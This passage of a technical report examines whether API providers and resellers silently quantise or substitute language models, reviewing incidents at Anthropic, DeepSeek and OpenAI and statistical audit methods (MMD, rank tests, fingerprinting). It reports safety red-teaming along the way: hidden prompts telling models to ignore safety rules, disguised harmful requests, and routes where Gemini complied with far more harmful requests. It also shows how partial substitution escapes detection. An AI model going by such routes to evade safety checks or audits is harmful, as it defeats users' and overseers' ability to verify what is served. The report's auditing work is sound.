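InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. The audit is much better evidence than a general impression because it counts the same behaviour over time. The symptoms fit Anthropic's explanation well, although the postmortem doesn't confirm every claim in the audit.

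Two other complaints are unresolved. Users on Reddit reported that Claude Code handed subtasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in the detailed logs. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't address this. If the reports are right, an evaluation of "Opus in Claude Code" may partly measure Haiku. Another user reported that instructions to be brief were still in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. That user's success with a workaround is weak evidence for Anthropic's diagnosis, though InfoQ treats it as support.

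### DeepSeek's cancelled switch and the one that went ahead

When DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash on 10 September 2026, it announced that the new model would answer all requests for the larger `deepseek-v4-pro` from 04:00 UTC on 14 September until V4.1 Pro was ready (DeepSeek, 2026). V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters. V4 Pro has about three times as many, with 1.6 trillion according to DeepSeek's technical report or 1.7 trillion according to Willison (2026), who looked at the August version in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*.

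DeepSeek abandoned the plan before it took effect. *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, dates the first notice to 9 September, a postponement to 10 September and the reversal to 11 September. *DeepSeek：9月14日后将继续提供V4 Pro的API调用服务* (2026), a brief item from the business news outlet 第一财经, also dates the reversal to 11 September.

DeepSeek's release announcement includes the plan to reroute V4 Pro, but its *Change Log* (2026) records a decision to keep serving the model "in response to user demand". The log entry is dated 10 September, a day before the news reports, so DeepSeek probably revised it later. The log lists no further change to V4 Pro up to mid-November. Claims that DeepSeek sent V4 Pro customers to V4.1 Flash therefore seem to be based on a notice that it withdrew.

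DeepSeek promised to bill the rerouted requests at the lower Flash price, so customers would not be charged for Pro while receiving a cheaper model. It made the promise in an email to API customers, which lionkor (2026) posted on a discussion site as *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)*. At peak hours, a million output tokens cost 8 yuan on Flash and 27 yuan on Pro. In the same email, DeepSeek claimed that V4.1 Flash had "comprehensively surpassed V4 Pro across all key metrics".

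DeepSeek's published scores support this only in part. On Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, V4.1 Flash scored 90.6 and V4 Pro 87.9. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, V4.1 Flash scored 36.8 without tools, against 42.7 for V4 Pro. A researcher who used that exam to track `deepseek-v4-pro` over time would have seen a drop of about six points on 14 September, even though scores on most of the agent benchmarks would have risen.

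A similar switch did go ahead for V4 Flash when DeepSeek retired it on 10 September and temporarily routed the name `deepseek-v4-flash` to V4.1 Flash. Customers who kept the old name got a model with almost twice as many parameters and higher scores, so the substitution was hardly a reduction. It still breaks any comparison over time, because in less than five months the name had referred to a preview from April, a retrained version from 31 July and then V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek also changed the model behind the older alias `deepseek-chat` at least ten times between May 2024 and April 2026, according to the log's entries.

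DeepSeek announced these changes, and it publishes its weights. A researcher who needs the July version of V4 Flash can still run it on other hardware, which is impossible with a closed model that its developer has retired.

### Claude Fable 5 and its weaker substitute

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. The company announced this arrangement, which reaches API customers through the retry setting described earlier. Its purpose is safety, but on a benchmark it is a kind of substitution. Because safety filters react to particular subjects, the weaker model may contribute to a score in computer security but not to one in general mathematics. To tell which model produced each reply, an evaluator has to save the model name returned with it.

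Users also reported that Fable 5 had unannounced limits on AI-development tasks. If so, a tester could mistake a deliberate restriction for a lack of ability. But nobody can tell from poor results alone whether the cause was a filter, low reasoning effort or a real weakness.

### What user complaints can establish

The evidence for the two OpenAI cases consists of complaints. In July 2026 users reported that OpenAI had temporarily lowered the reasoning effort of GPT-5.6 Sol without announcing it, and in September there were complaints about the newly released GPT-6 Astra. No known measurement compares either model on the same tasks before and after the alleged change. The July reports concern reasoning effort, not the model's weights or their precision.

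With enough users, some will complain that a model has got worse even when nothing has changed. If a model normally gives good results on 80% of tasks, a user who gives it ten tasks a day will, by chance alone, see at least half of them fail on about one day in thirty. Among a million such users, that is roughly 33,000 people on any given day. Some of them will post about it, and others who have had a bad day will recognise the description.

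Users also can't see the settings that might explain a change. If a long job takes an hour on Monday but eight minutes on Tuesday, with a worse result, the provider may have cut reasoning effort, or the model may have stopped early or failed to read a file. Replies can also get faster because the serving code is more efficient. OpenAI says it used GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite its production kernels, the core code that carries out the model's arithmetic, and to find calculations that the servers could do in advance, do in parallel or skip.

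API customers can check a suspected cut in reasoning effort more easily than app subscribers. They pay for thinking tokens, so they can compare output token counts on identical prompts over several weeks. A large fall in the average would be stronger evidence of a change than waiting time, which also depends on how busy the servers are.

In both Anthropic cases, users noticed that something had gone wrong before the company's evaluations detected the problem, but they were much less reliable about the cause. In 2025 some accused Anthropic of saving money, when the causes were a routing error and two software faults. In 2026 a single bug led to seemingly unrelated complaints about forgetfulness and usage limits. A sudden rise in complaints is therefore a good reason to rerun an evaluation, but very weak evidence that a model has been quantised.

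### Causes of the recorded cases

| Cause | Case | Was the API affected? | Known extent | Who raised it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults in serving software | Claude, August–September 2025 | Yes | Misrouting reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour; no figures for the other two faults | Users |
| Default setting, bug and prompt in an app | Claude Code, March–April 2026 | No | No share of traffic published; the prompt cost 3% on one evaluation | Users |
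| Safety measure | Claude Fable 5, from June 2026 | Yes, if the customer sets up a retry | Depends on the subject of the requests | Anthropic |
| Retirement of an old model | DeepSeek V4 Flash, September 2026 | Yes | All requests under the old name | DeepSeek |
| Planned replacement, cancelled | DeepSeek V4 Pro, September 2026 | No | None | DeepSeek |
| Alleged cut in reasoning effort | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Unclear | No known measurement | Users |
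| Unknown | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Unclear | No known measurement | Users |

These rows include no closed model that its developer is known to have quantised after release. How reassuring this is depends on how likely such a change would be to become known. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer quantised a particular model after launch. If users or staff would expose such a change 90% of the time, the lack of any report should lower that estimate to about 4%. If they would expose it only 10% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 28%.

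The first figure seems closer for a crude conversion that badly damaged a popular model, since customers' own tests would expose it. The second is more realistic for a careful conversion to 8 bits, which would not cause obvious errors such as Thai characters in English replies. Its effect on most benchmarks could be smaller than the noise that hid Anthropic's misrouting for weeks, and the provider would have no obvious reason to publish a postmortem if nobody complained. Anthropic noticed in December 2024 that its servers sometimes dropped the most probable token. It described this problem nine months later in the postmortem, when the problem helped to explain a fault that users had noticed.

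The list also depends on which companies choose to explain what happened. Anthropic accounts for three of the six cases and nearly all the technical detail, largely because it published two long postmortems. That doesn't mean its service was less reliable than OpenAI's or Google's, because a company that fixed similar faults without disclosing them would not appear in the table.

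## Audits of companies that host or resell other developers' models

Most of the incidents above became public because a company decided to explain them. Audits don't depend on such disclosures, because an auditor can send the same prompts to an endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model and compare the replies.

So far, researchers have mostly audited companies that sell other developers' models, either by hosting open-weight models on their own machines or by reselling access to closed ones. In both groups, some endpoints clearly behave differently from the advertised model. The audits rarely establish why, and they provide much less evidence about developers' own APIs than they may seem to.

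### Comparing a host's replies with the published weights

A language model that samples its replies rarely writes the same text twice, so even a host running the unaltered model will usually return different text from the auditor's own copy. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore compares a set of the host's replies with a set from the auditor's copy. If replies differ more between the two sets than within each set, the sets probably come from different distributions.

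The auditor sends each prompt several times to the host and to the reference weights, with the same settings. A function called a kernel then scores how similar two replies to the same prompt are. The kernel that worked best for Gao and colleagues simply counts the positions at which two replies have the same token:

k(y, y′) = Σ 1{y(i) = y′(i)}

Here y(i) is the token at position i, and 1{…} equals 1 if the tokens match and 0 if they don't. Padding fills out the shorter reply. This is the Hamming kernel, named after the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two strings differ.

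The test combines the scores into a single number, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If p and p′ are two replies from the reference weights, q and q′ are two from the host, and E stands for the average, then

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 · E[k(p, q)]

The first two terms measure how similar replies are within each set, and the third measures how similar they are across the sets. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. In practice the auditor has only a sample, so they estimate each average from all the available pairs.

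Suppose a prompt asks for a three-letter word, and each letter counts as a token. The reference weights return CAT, CAT and CAR, and the host returns COT, COT and COG.

| Pairs compared | Total matches | Number of pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reference replies | 7 | 3 | 2.33 |
| Two host replies | 7 | 3 | 2.33 |
| One reply from each | 13 | 9 | 1.44 |

The MMD is 2.33 + 2.33 − 2 × 1.44 = 1.78. The auditor can use a permutation test to check whether chance could produce such a value. The test pools all six replies and divides them into two groups of three again. There are ten possible divisions, including the original one, and the other nine each give an MMD of at most 0.11. The p-value is the share of divisions with an MMD at least as large as the original, so here it is 1/10.

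That isn't strong evidence, because six replies can never give a smaller p-value. With hundreds of replies there are too many divisions to list, so the auditor uses a random selection. Gao and colleagues mostly used a method that takes more computation, repeatedly drawing two fresh samples from the reference weights to see how large the MMD gets by chance. The permutation test had similar power when they tried it.

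The Hamming kernel compares each position separately, so it can miss differences in how letters are combined. Suppose the reference weights produce AA or BB with equal probability, and the host produces AB or BA with equal probability. Each letter is equally common at each position in both sets, so the MMD is zero even though the two never produce the same string. Other kernels can detect any difference in principle, but they need far more replies.

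### The 2024 audit of Llama hosts

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on five open-weight models that they had quantised or watermarked themselves (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written). With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% across these alterations.

"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests from the summer of 2024 on 31 endpoints at nine companies, which served four of Meta's Llama models. To avoid wrongly accusing a host, an endpoint was flagged only if its replies differed from those of the reference weights run at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision in at least half of ten repeated tests. Each test cost less than a dollar. Eleven of the 31 endpoints were flagged.

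| Host | Endpoints flagged | Endpoints tested |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Groq | 2 | 4 |
| Fireworks AI | 1 | 4 |
| Azure AI Studio | 0 | 4 |
| Deepinfra | 0 | 4 |
| Together AI | 0 | 4 |
| Replicate | 0 | 2 |
| Anyscale | 0 | 1 |

Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. On a small set of programming problems, Meta's weights for Llama 3.1 8B solved 67% at 32 bits, while Groq's endpoint solved 26% and Perplexity's 6%. Fireworks's endpoint for the same model solved 68%, although the test had flagged it too. These accuracies are a rough guide at best, since Meta's weights solved only 39% at 16 bits.

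The test can't identify why the 11 endpoints differed from the reference weights, though people often cite them as evidence of secret quantisation. Fine-tuning, a watermark, a different temperature or a different template around the user's prompt would also change the replies. The standard template for Llama 3.1 inserts the current date, and the hosts evidently didn't use it, because the token counts they reported didn't fit. Gao and colleagues noticed this and switched to the older Llama 3 template for their own copy. Otherwise they might have flagged hosts for leaving out the date. Perplexity's replies were less varied than those of the reference weights, which could come from a lower temperature as easily as from quantisation.

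An endpoint that passed may still have been quantised. The test flagged 8-bit copies of the two 70B models at least 92% of the time, but flagged those of the two 8B models at most 12% of the time. Together AI's Llama 3.1 endpoints all passed, although they were in its "Turbo" tier, which the company openly ran at FP8.

Percy Liang, the paper's second author, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and states that no host saw the results before publication. The connection is a reason to repeat the test independently, but all hosts were tested in the same way, and four companies with no such connection also passed on every endpoint.

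### Later audits of open-weight hosts

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that needs only one reply per prompt from the host. The auditor generates 100 replies to the same prompt with the reference weights, scores these and the host's reply by how predictable their tokens are under the reference model, and records where the host's reply ranks. If the host runs the same model, its replies are equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If too many land near the top, the bottom or the middle, the host is running something else. The prompts come from real chatbot conversations, so a dishonest host would find it harder to recognise the audit and send those requests to the proper model.

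Zhu and colleagues tried this test and the MMD on four commercial endpoints. Both tests flagged the Llama 3.2 3B endpoints at the hosts Nebius and Novita in more than 94% of trials. Neither flagged Gemma 2 9B at Nebius in most trials.

On the Hugging Face Inference API, the MMD flagged Mistral 7B every time, while the rank test flagged it 19% of the time. The API left out the space at the start of each reply, which moved every character one position to the left, so hardly any matched. After the researchers put the space back, the MMD flagged the endpoint only 21% of the time. An auditor who used only the MMD could have wrongly accused Hugging Face of changing the model.

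Both audits used small or medium-sized models that the researchers could run themselves. Running the largest open-weight models is often impractical. Gao and colleagues couldn't run Llama 3.1 405B, so they could only compare its hosts with one another. The FP8 version of Kimi K2 needs at least 16 processors to run with a long context. Auditors of such models tend to use the developer's own API as the reference, which means trusting the developer to serve its model properly.

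*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) took this approach for the Chinese technology company Tencent, comparing six third-party hosts of a DeepSeek model with DeepSeek's official API. It gave each host 12 unfinished texts, requested the next token many times, and compared the frequency of each token with the probability that the official API reported. Its measure of the difference, a form of KL divergence, is close to zero for identical distributions. A second test of the official API gave −0.0007. All six hosts differed significantly from the official API, with values from 0.12 at DeepInfra to 0.57 at Aliyun, Alibaba's cloud.

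DeepInfra had the smallest value, although it was the only one of the six hosts with FP8 in its label. Either the change to FP8 was harmless, or the other hosts had altered something that matters more. The researchers couldn't determine whether any host had used a different model version, precision or serving software.

The differences also had little connection with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The results were more worrying on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. At the host DigitalOcean, whose replies occasionally strayed furthest from the reference, the pass rate fell from 83% on the quarter of tasks that exposed the model least to 14% on the quarter that exposed it most. Lower fidelity may explain the drop, since long tasks give a model more chances to go wrong, but this is only a hypothesis. Long tasks are also harder for an unaltered model,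 and the gap between DigitalOcean and the comparison didn't grow steadily with exposure.

Moonshot AI audits companies that host its models with the Kimi Vendor Verifier. According to Wu, Ying and colleagues, it sends each host about 4,000 requests and compares the results with official replies and labels. It checks whether the model calls tools at the right moments and in the right format, processes images correctly, sustains long reasoning and completes programming tasks. These checks are more useful to most customers than a distance between output distributions, because they test whether the endpoint works. However, the questions are fixed, so a host could learn to recognise them. Moonshot also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since people who try Kimi at a bad host may blame the model.

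Hosts change their configurations over time, so any of these results may be out of date within weeks. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a measurement study of open-weight hosts, recommends publishing the measurement period, provider, model variant and context limit with the data behind each figure. These details seem to be the least that an evaluation run on a third-party host should report.

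### Resellers of closed models

A reseller of a closed model doesn't have the weights, so it forwards the customer's request to the developer or another intermediary and passes the reply back. The studies call such companies gateways, relays or shadow APIs. Any company in the chain could send the request to a cheaper model, add hidden instructions or cut the text short, and the customer would see only a plausible reply with the requested model's name attached.

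Some published research relies on such services. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined the code published with papers from two major conferences in 2024. Of the 92 projects that used language model APIs, 21 sent requests to at least one shadow API. By searching for the same web addresses elsewhere, the researchers identified 17 such services in the code of 187 papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed venues. Most of these papers' authors worked in places such as China, where OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell access. Price is another attraction, which a later section on research budgets discusses.

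Zhang and colleagues counted a service as a shadow API only if it sold access with its own credentials and didn't document where it sent requests. This definition excludes OpenRouter and the large clouds. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Four of the services had shut down before the researchers finished writing, so nobody can now repeat experiments that went through them.

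The researchers audited three of the services in depth between September and December 2025. They tested eight models on each, 24 endpoints in all, and used the developers' official APIs as the reference. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the most striking result. It scored 83.82% on MedQA, a set of questions from American medical licensing exams, through Google's API, but about 37% through each of the three resellers. Its scores on a legal benchmark were 40 to 43 points lower through the resellers. Other endpoints came close to the official scores. One reseller's mathematics and science scores were within 3 points of the official ones on average, and its GPT-5 mini scored slightly higher than OpenAI's on GPQA.

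Safety results also differed. When the researchers disguised harmful requests by reversing their letters, Gemini 2.5 Flash received a harmfulness score of 0.90 through Google's API and about 0.67 through the resellers. A safety paper that used one of these resellers would have made Google's model look safer than it was. Under a different attack, GPT-5 mini's scores were very low on both services, at 0.04 through one reseller and 0.02 through OpenAI.

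### Fingerprinting and its mistakes

Zhang and colleagues used a fingerprinting tool, LLMmap, to find out which models the resellers were using. LLMmap sends a fixed set of questions chosen to draw different replies from different models. It converts the replies into a list of numbers and finds the known model whose stored numbers are closest. In the audit, 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but their numbers were unusually far from the stored ones.

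The 11 mismatches are more varied than the headline figure suggests.

| What the endpoint matched | Endpoints | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A small open-weight model from another developer | 4 | GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B |
| A larger or newer model from the same developer | 4 | GPT-5 mini matched GPT-5 |
| Another DeepSeek model | 3 | DeepSeek-Reasoner matched DeepSeek-Chat |

Only the first group looks like a clear swindle. A reseller has no obvious reason to send requests for GPT-5 mini to the more expensive GPT-5, so some matches in the second group may be confusions between similar models. A reseller might also have substituted a newer model because it cost less, as Zhang and colleagues suggest for two endpoints that sold Gemini 2.0 Flash and matched Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek-Reasoner and DeepSeek-Chat differ in whether thinking is switched on, so two of the three mismatches in the last group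 could mean that the reseller had switched it off.

In the first group, LLMmap matched the endpoints that two resellers sold as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a model with nine billion parameters. Yet these endpoints scored only 2 to 8 points below OpenAI's on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, and a model that small could hardly come that close. LLMmap always returns the nearest model in its reference set, even if that model is far away. These endpoints were at distances of 21 and 24 from GLM-4-9B, whereas OpenAI's own GPT-5 was 13 from its stored point. The resellers were more likely running a strong model missing from that set, or GPT-5 itself with a hidden prompt or different settings.

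Gemini 2.5 Flash had the correct fingerprint at all three resellers, although its medical and legal scores had fallen sharply. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut the model's thinking budget to save money. A smaller budget would leave the fingerprint intact, but it is surprising that three supposedly independent companies arrived at almost the same score. They may have bought access from the same supplier, or the replies may have been cut off in the same way. A correct fingerprint therefore doesn't guarantee that a reseller's endpoint performs like the official one.

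A controlled check gives some reason to trust the overall finding. The researchers built six endpoints, three honest and three with a substituted model, and LLMmap classified them correctly 96% of the time. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints in 3% of trials. At that rate, fewer than one false flag would be expected among 24 honest endpoints. But the honest endpoints had no hidden prompts or unusual settings, so the 3% rate doesn't measure how often such changes would be mistaken for a substitution.

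Something was clearly wrong at many of these endpoints, but it is less certain how many of them used another model. The figure of 45.83% isn't an estimate for the market, because it describes only 24 endpoints at three resellers that the researchers chose partly for their popularity.

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten anonymised gateways with a different kind of fingerprint. They asked 55 questions about mathematics, science, geography and recent events and required replies in a fixed format. They then used a classifier trained on official replies to identify which model had written each reply, based on features such as correctness, number of reasoning steps and length. The classifier attributed 97% of the replies from OpenAI's own GPT-5 to the right model. Among the nine gateways that offered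 GPT-5, it attributed between 13% and 97% of the supposed GPT-5 replies to that model, and less than half at three of them.

At one of those three gateways, GPT-4o also recalled a previously stated preference in only one of five attempts near the end of a 25-turn conversation, whereas the official API succeeded in all five. Lin and colleagues couldn't tell whether the gateway had switched to a weaker model or deleted old messages to save tokens.

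### Resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5

The newest audit, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), covers more companies than the earlier ones, and the models it covers are still in wide use. It tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, it used 25 questions that the official API answered correctly and that at least two of three cheaper models tended to get wrong. It asked each question five times and compared each relay's share of correct answers with the official API's.

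Of the ten relays that charged less than the developers, seven gave significantly different results for at least one model. Only two of the ten that charged the same or more did so. This difference between the price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and Zhang and colleagues had found no relation between price and lost accuracy. But the worst individual results are hard to explain as noise. One of the cheaper relays answered 41% of the Opus 5 questions correctly, compared with 100% for Anthropic's API.

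The researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later with 35 combinations of relay and model, and seven gained or lost a flag. One relay had matched OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra in the first round but fell about 25 points behind them in the second. Some of these changes may be statistical noise, but a researcher who checks a relay only once, before a long experiment, can't rely on that result for the whole experiment.

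For identical requests, five relays billed for between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did. Either they were adding a large amount of hidden text to every request or counting tokens that didn't exist. Long hidden instructions could change the answers considerably even if the relay used the right model. Four relays also returned tool calls in the first round although the request had forbidden them, which would be a serious problem in an evaluation of agents.

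BazaarLink Research's *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026) gives a much lower estimate, reporting signs of substitution at 10 of 171 reseller endpoints in April 2026. Under a stricter rule that required repeated observations, only 2 of 149 endpoints showed such signs. BazaarLink has a commercial interest in this market, and its tests may be less sensitive than the university researchers'. Still, the gap between 6% and 46% shows how strongly such figures depend on which resellers are tested and what counts as a sign of substitution.

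### One Gemini name on two routes

A well-documented router can also return different results from the developer's own API. In June 2026 an independent tester sent 100 harmful requests to `gemini-3.1-pro-preview` through OpenRouter and through Google's own API at the same time. Both routes used the same system prompt, which told the model to be as helpful as possible. Eleven other language models graded the replies. By their median verdict, the model complied with 57% of the requests through OpenRouter and 12% through Google.

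OpenRouter offered two routes to the model, which it labelled as Google's Vertex AI and AI Studio services. The tester tried each separately, and both returned the same dated version name. On 25 requests, the model complied through Vertex AI but refused through AI Studio, and the reverse never happened. Even on OpenRouter's dated version, the compliance rate fell from 57% to 19% over twelve days, by a simpler measure that counted explicit acceptances.

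This small test covered one model name on one router, mostly with a single reply per request, and OpenRouter supplied the labels for the two routes. The result still bears directly on safety evaluations, because if both routes led to Google, then Google was serving the model in two configurations with very different refusal rates. A different hidden prompt could explain the difference without any change to the weights.

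### What these audits imply for developers' own APIs

A third of Llama endpoints differed from Meta's weights, but the audits don't support the conclusion that a similar share of closed models differ from what their developers tested. The hosts in the 2024 audit sold the same product as their competitors, so every saving on computation let them lower their prices or keep more of the revenue. A developer is the main source of its closed model and sets the price itself. If it wants to offer something cheaper, it can release a smaller model under a new name, as OpenAI did with the three sizes of GPT-5.6. Customers who discover a hidden reduction will also distrust everything else the developer sells, whereas a shadow API can close and reopen under another name.

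Developers also have some incentives to quantise their closed models. A developer that runs short of processors can't easily send its customers elsewhere, and it knows that nobody outside can compare its replies with reference weights. Estimates of how often developers quantise closed models have to come from evidence other than these audits, such as the statements and incidents in the earlier sections.

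Audits of resellers are even less informative about quantisation. A reseller can't quantise GPT-5 or Claude, because it doesn't have the weights. Only the developer, or a cloud provider that serves the model by agreement, could do that. A reseller's endpoint can still differ from the official one because it serves a different model, uses different settings or alters the text.

These audits also use the developer's API as the reference, so they can't detect changes the developer makes to the model behind it. If Anthropic converted Opus 5 to 8 bits, a reseller that forwarded every request to Anthropic would return replies from the same 8-bit model as the official API, and the audit would find no difference. The DeepSeek audit has the same limitation, although anyone with enough hardware could check DeepSeek's API against the published weights.

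The repeated official measurements provide a little evidence about stability. Wu, Zhao and colleagues collected several sets of replies from the official APIs in their first round. GPT-6 Astra's share of correct answers stayed between 95% and 99%, about as much variation as one would expect from 125 replies. A drastic change during the study is therefore unlikely, but a small one could have gone unnoticed because the researchers had chosen questions that the official model could answer easily.

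Testers could learn more by comparing the official channels with one another. Anthropic states that snapshots with the same date are identical on every platform. Gao and colleagues' method could test that claim by comparing a sample from the Claude API with one from Amazon Bedrock, provided that both accept the same settings. Bedrock's Llama endpoints failed in 2024, which doesn't show that its Claude endpoints would fail today but is a good reason to run the test. If the two samples differed, researchers would know that a Claude score depends on the platform, but not which platform serves the model that Anthropic benchmarked.

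## How far outside tests can detect a quantised or substituted model

Audits of hosts and resellers have found many large differences, but careful quantisation changes a model's replies much less. Testers who see only text can usually recognise a different model. They detect some 4-bit copies and miss most 8-bit copies of small models. Log probabilities or help from the provider make the tests far more sensitive. But most of these methods compare an endpoint with published weights, so they can't show whether a closed model runs at reduced precision.

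### What text alone reveals

Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the replies of four open-weight models, with between 7 and 72 billion parameters, from those of their FP8 and INT8 quantised copies. They generated 10,000 training replies and 1,000 test replies with each version of each model. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had told different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in one family about 80% of the time. Quantisation evidently changes a model's style too little for this method to detect, although the method can detect when a different model has been substituted.

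Asking the model doesn't help either. Cai and colleagues put questions such as "Who are you?" to original and FP8 models 500 times each, and the replies gave at most the model's family and developer. Direct questions about size or quantisation were answered correctly less than 5% of the time, and often led to refusals or invented figures. A model's information about itself comes from its training data and its prompt, and rounding the weights afterwards adds nothing to either. Even the name a model gives is unreliable, since a one-line hidden prompt telling the models that they were Meta's LLaMA made them much less likely to identify themselves correctly.

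The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test from the host audits is more sensitive, but it weakens quickly when only some replies come from the altered model. If ε is the share of such replies, the endpoint's output is a mixture:

P_mixed = (1 − ε) · P_spec + ε · P_alt

The mixture differs from the advertised model by only ε times as much as the altered model does, and the MMD squares that difference:

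MMD(P_spec, P_mixed) = ε² · MMD(P_spec, P_alt)

When 20% of replies are altered, the MMD falls to 4% of its full value. The MMD of 1.78 in the earlier example with three-letter words would shrink to 0.07. The auditor would need roughly 25 times as many replies to distinguish it from chance.

Cai and colleagues measured this effect by mixing replies from INT8 copies of two 70-billion-parameter Llama models with replies from the originals. When 20% of the replies came from the quantised copy, the test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an unaltered model. For three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it flagged fewer than 20% of cases even when every reply came from the quantised copy. Mixtures can also arise by accident, as in Anthropic's 2025 routing fault.

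### Ranking one reply among a hundred

The rank-based uniformity test, which Zhu and colleagues used on commercial hosts, gets more information from each request by ranking the endpoint's single reply among 100 replies from the reference weights. To score a reply, the auditor finds each token's position among the reference model's most likely next tokens, where 1 is the most likely, and summarises these positions on a logarithmic scale. The auditor then calculates r, the share of reference replies that score lower than the endpoint's reply, breaking ties at random. After doing this for 100 prompts, the auditor uses the Cramér–von Mises test to measure how far the values of r depart from an even spread between 0 and 1.

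With n prompts and the values of r sorted from smallest to largest, the test computes

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r(i))²

With four prompts, an even spread would put r near 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Values of 0.10, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90 give ω² = 0.02, which is unremarkable. Values of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.61, which an endpoint serving the reference model would exceed less than 5% of the time. In the second case, the endpoint's replies contain too many tokens to which the reference model assigns low probability.

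Zhu and colleagues tested the method on quantised copies of three small models, varying the share of altered replies from 0 to 100%. The table gives the average detection rate over that range.

| Model | 4-bit copy, rank test | 4-bit copy, MMD | 8-bit copy, rank test | 8-bit copy, MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64% | 63% | 13% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B | 59% | 50% | 5% | 9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39% | 21% | 5% | 4% |

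A test that flagged endpoints at random 5% of the time would average 5%, so both methods were almost useless for detecting the 8-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma. The rank test was much better at detecting a hidden prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules, averaging between 86% and 90%, so hidden prompts can evidently change the text far more than rounding does.

### How many requests an audit needs

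*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) calculates how many requests an auditor needs to detect substitution when a provider replaces only some replies. Its tool, IRIS, requests random digits or short random strings from the endpoint. Language models are poor random number generators, and each has its own biases. A classifier trained on labelled replies scores each new reply by how atypical it is of the advertised model. A reply whose score exceeds a chosen threshold counts as a "tell".

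Let ε be the share of requests that go to the substitute, and q the probability that a reply from the substitute is a tell. Each request then has a probability of at least εq of producing a tell. The probability that m independent requests produce none is at most (1 − εq)^m, which is smaller than e^(−εqm). To keep the chance of missing the substitution at or below δ, the auditor needs

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

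requests, rounded up. If the provider replaces 20% of replies, one in ten of the substitute's replies is a tell, and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of missing it, then m = ln(20) / (0.2 × 0.1), or about 150.

This calculation leaves out false alarms. The auditor flags the endpoint after one tell, so the honest model must almost never produce one. To keep false alarms below 5% over 150 requests, IRIS requires an honest tell rate of at most 0.05/150, or one in 3,000. If the rate were 1%, the auditor would flag 78% of honest endpoints. Confirming a rate as low as one in 3,000 would take about 9,000 replies from the honest model with no tells.

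When two models' replies overlap too much for such a strict threshold, the auditor has to compare how often telltale signs occur. The number of requests needed then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, where ε is the share of altered replies, so halving that share quadruples the number of requests. Detecting a quantised copy will usually require this larger number because its replies are so similar to the original's.

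The working version of IRIS compares frequencies in this way, using 80 requests. With 30% of replies replaced, it detected the substitution 85% of the time on average, and it wrongly flagged 1.7% of endpoints where nothing had been replaced. The detection rate covers 218 of 272 pairs of models; the other 54 were too hard to tell apart, often because the two models were closely related. IRIS also found differences between 14 of 15 pairs of hosts that served the same open-weight model. The researchers attribute these differences to quantisation and low-level software, although the replies alone aren't enough to distinguish the two causes.

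### The cost of tolerating honest differences

Before accusing a host of substitution, an auditor has to rule out innocent differences. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that hidden prompts can distort text enough for a test to wrongly flag an honest provider. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) address this by first deciding which configurations count as honest. These configurations include various temperatures, repetition penalties and a default system prompt, as well as FP8 and INT4 weights.

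The auditor collects ordinary text from the endpoint and scores each reply with a local copy of the advertised model:

z = Σ (s(t) − H(t)) / √(Σ σ²(t))

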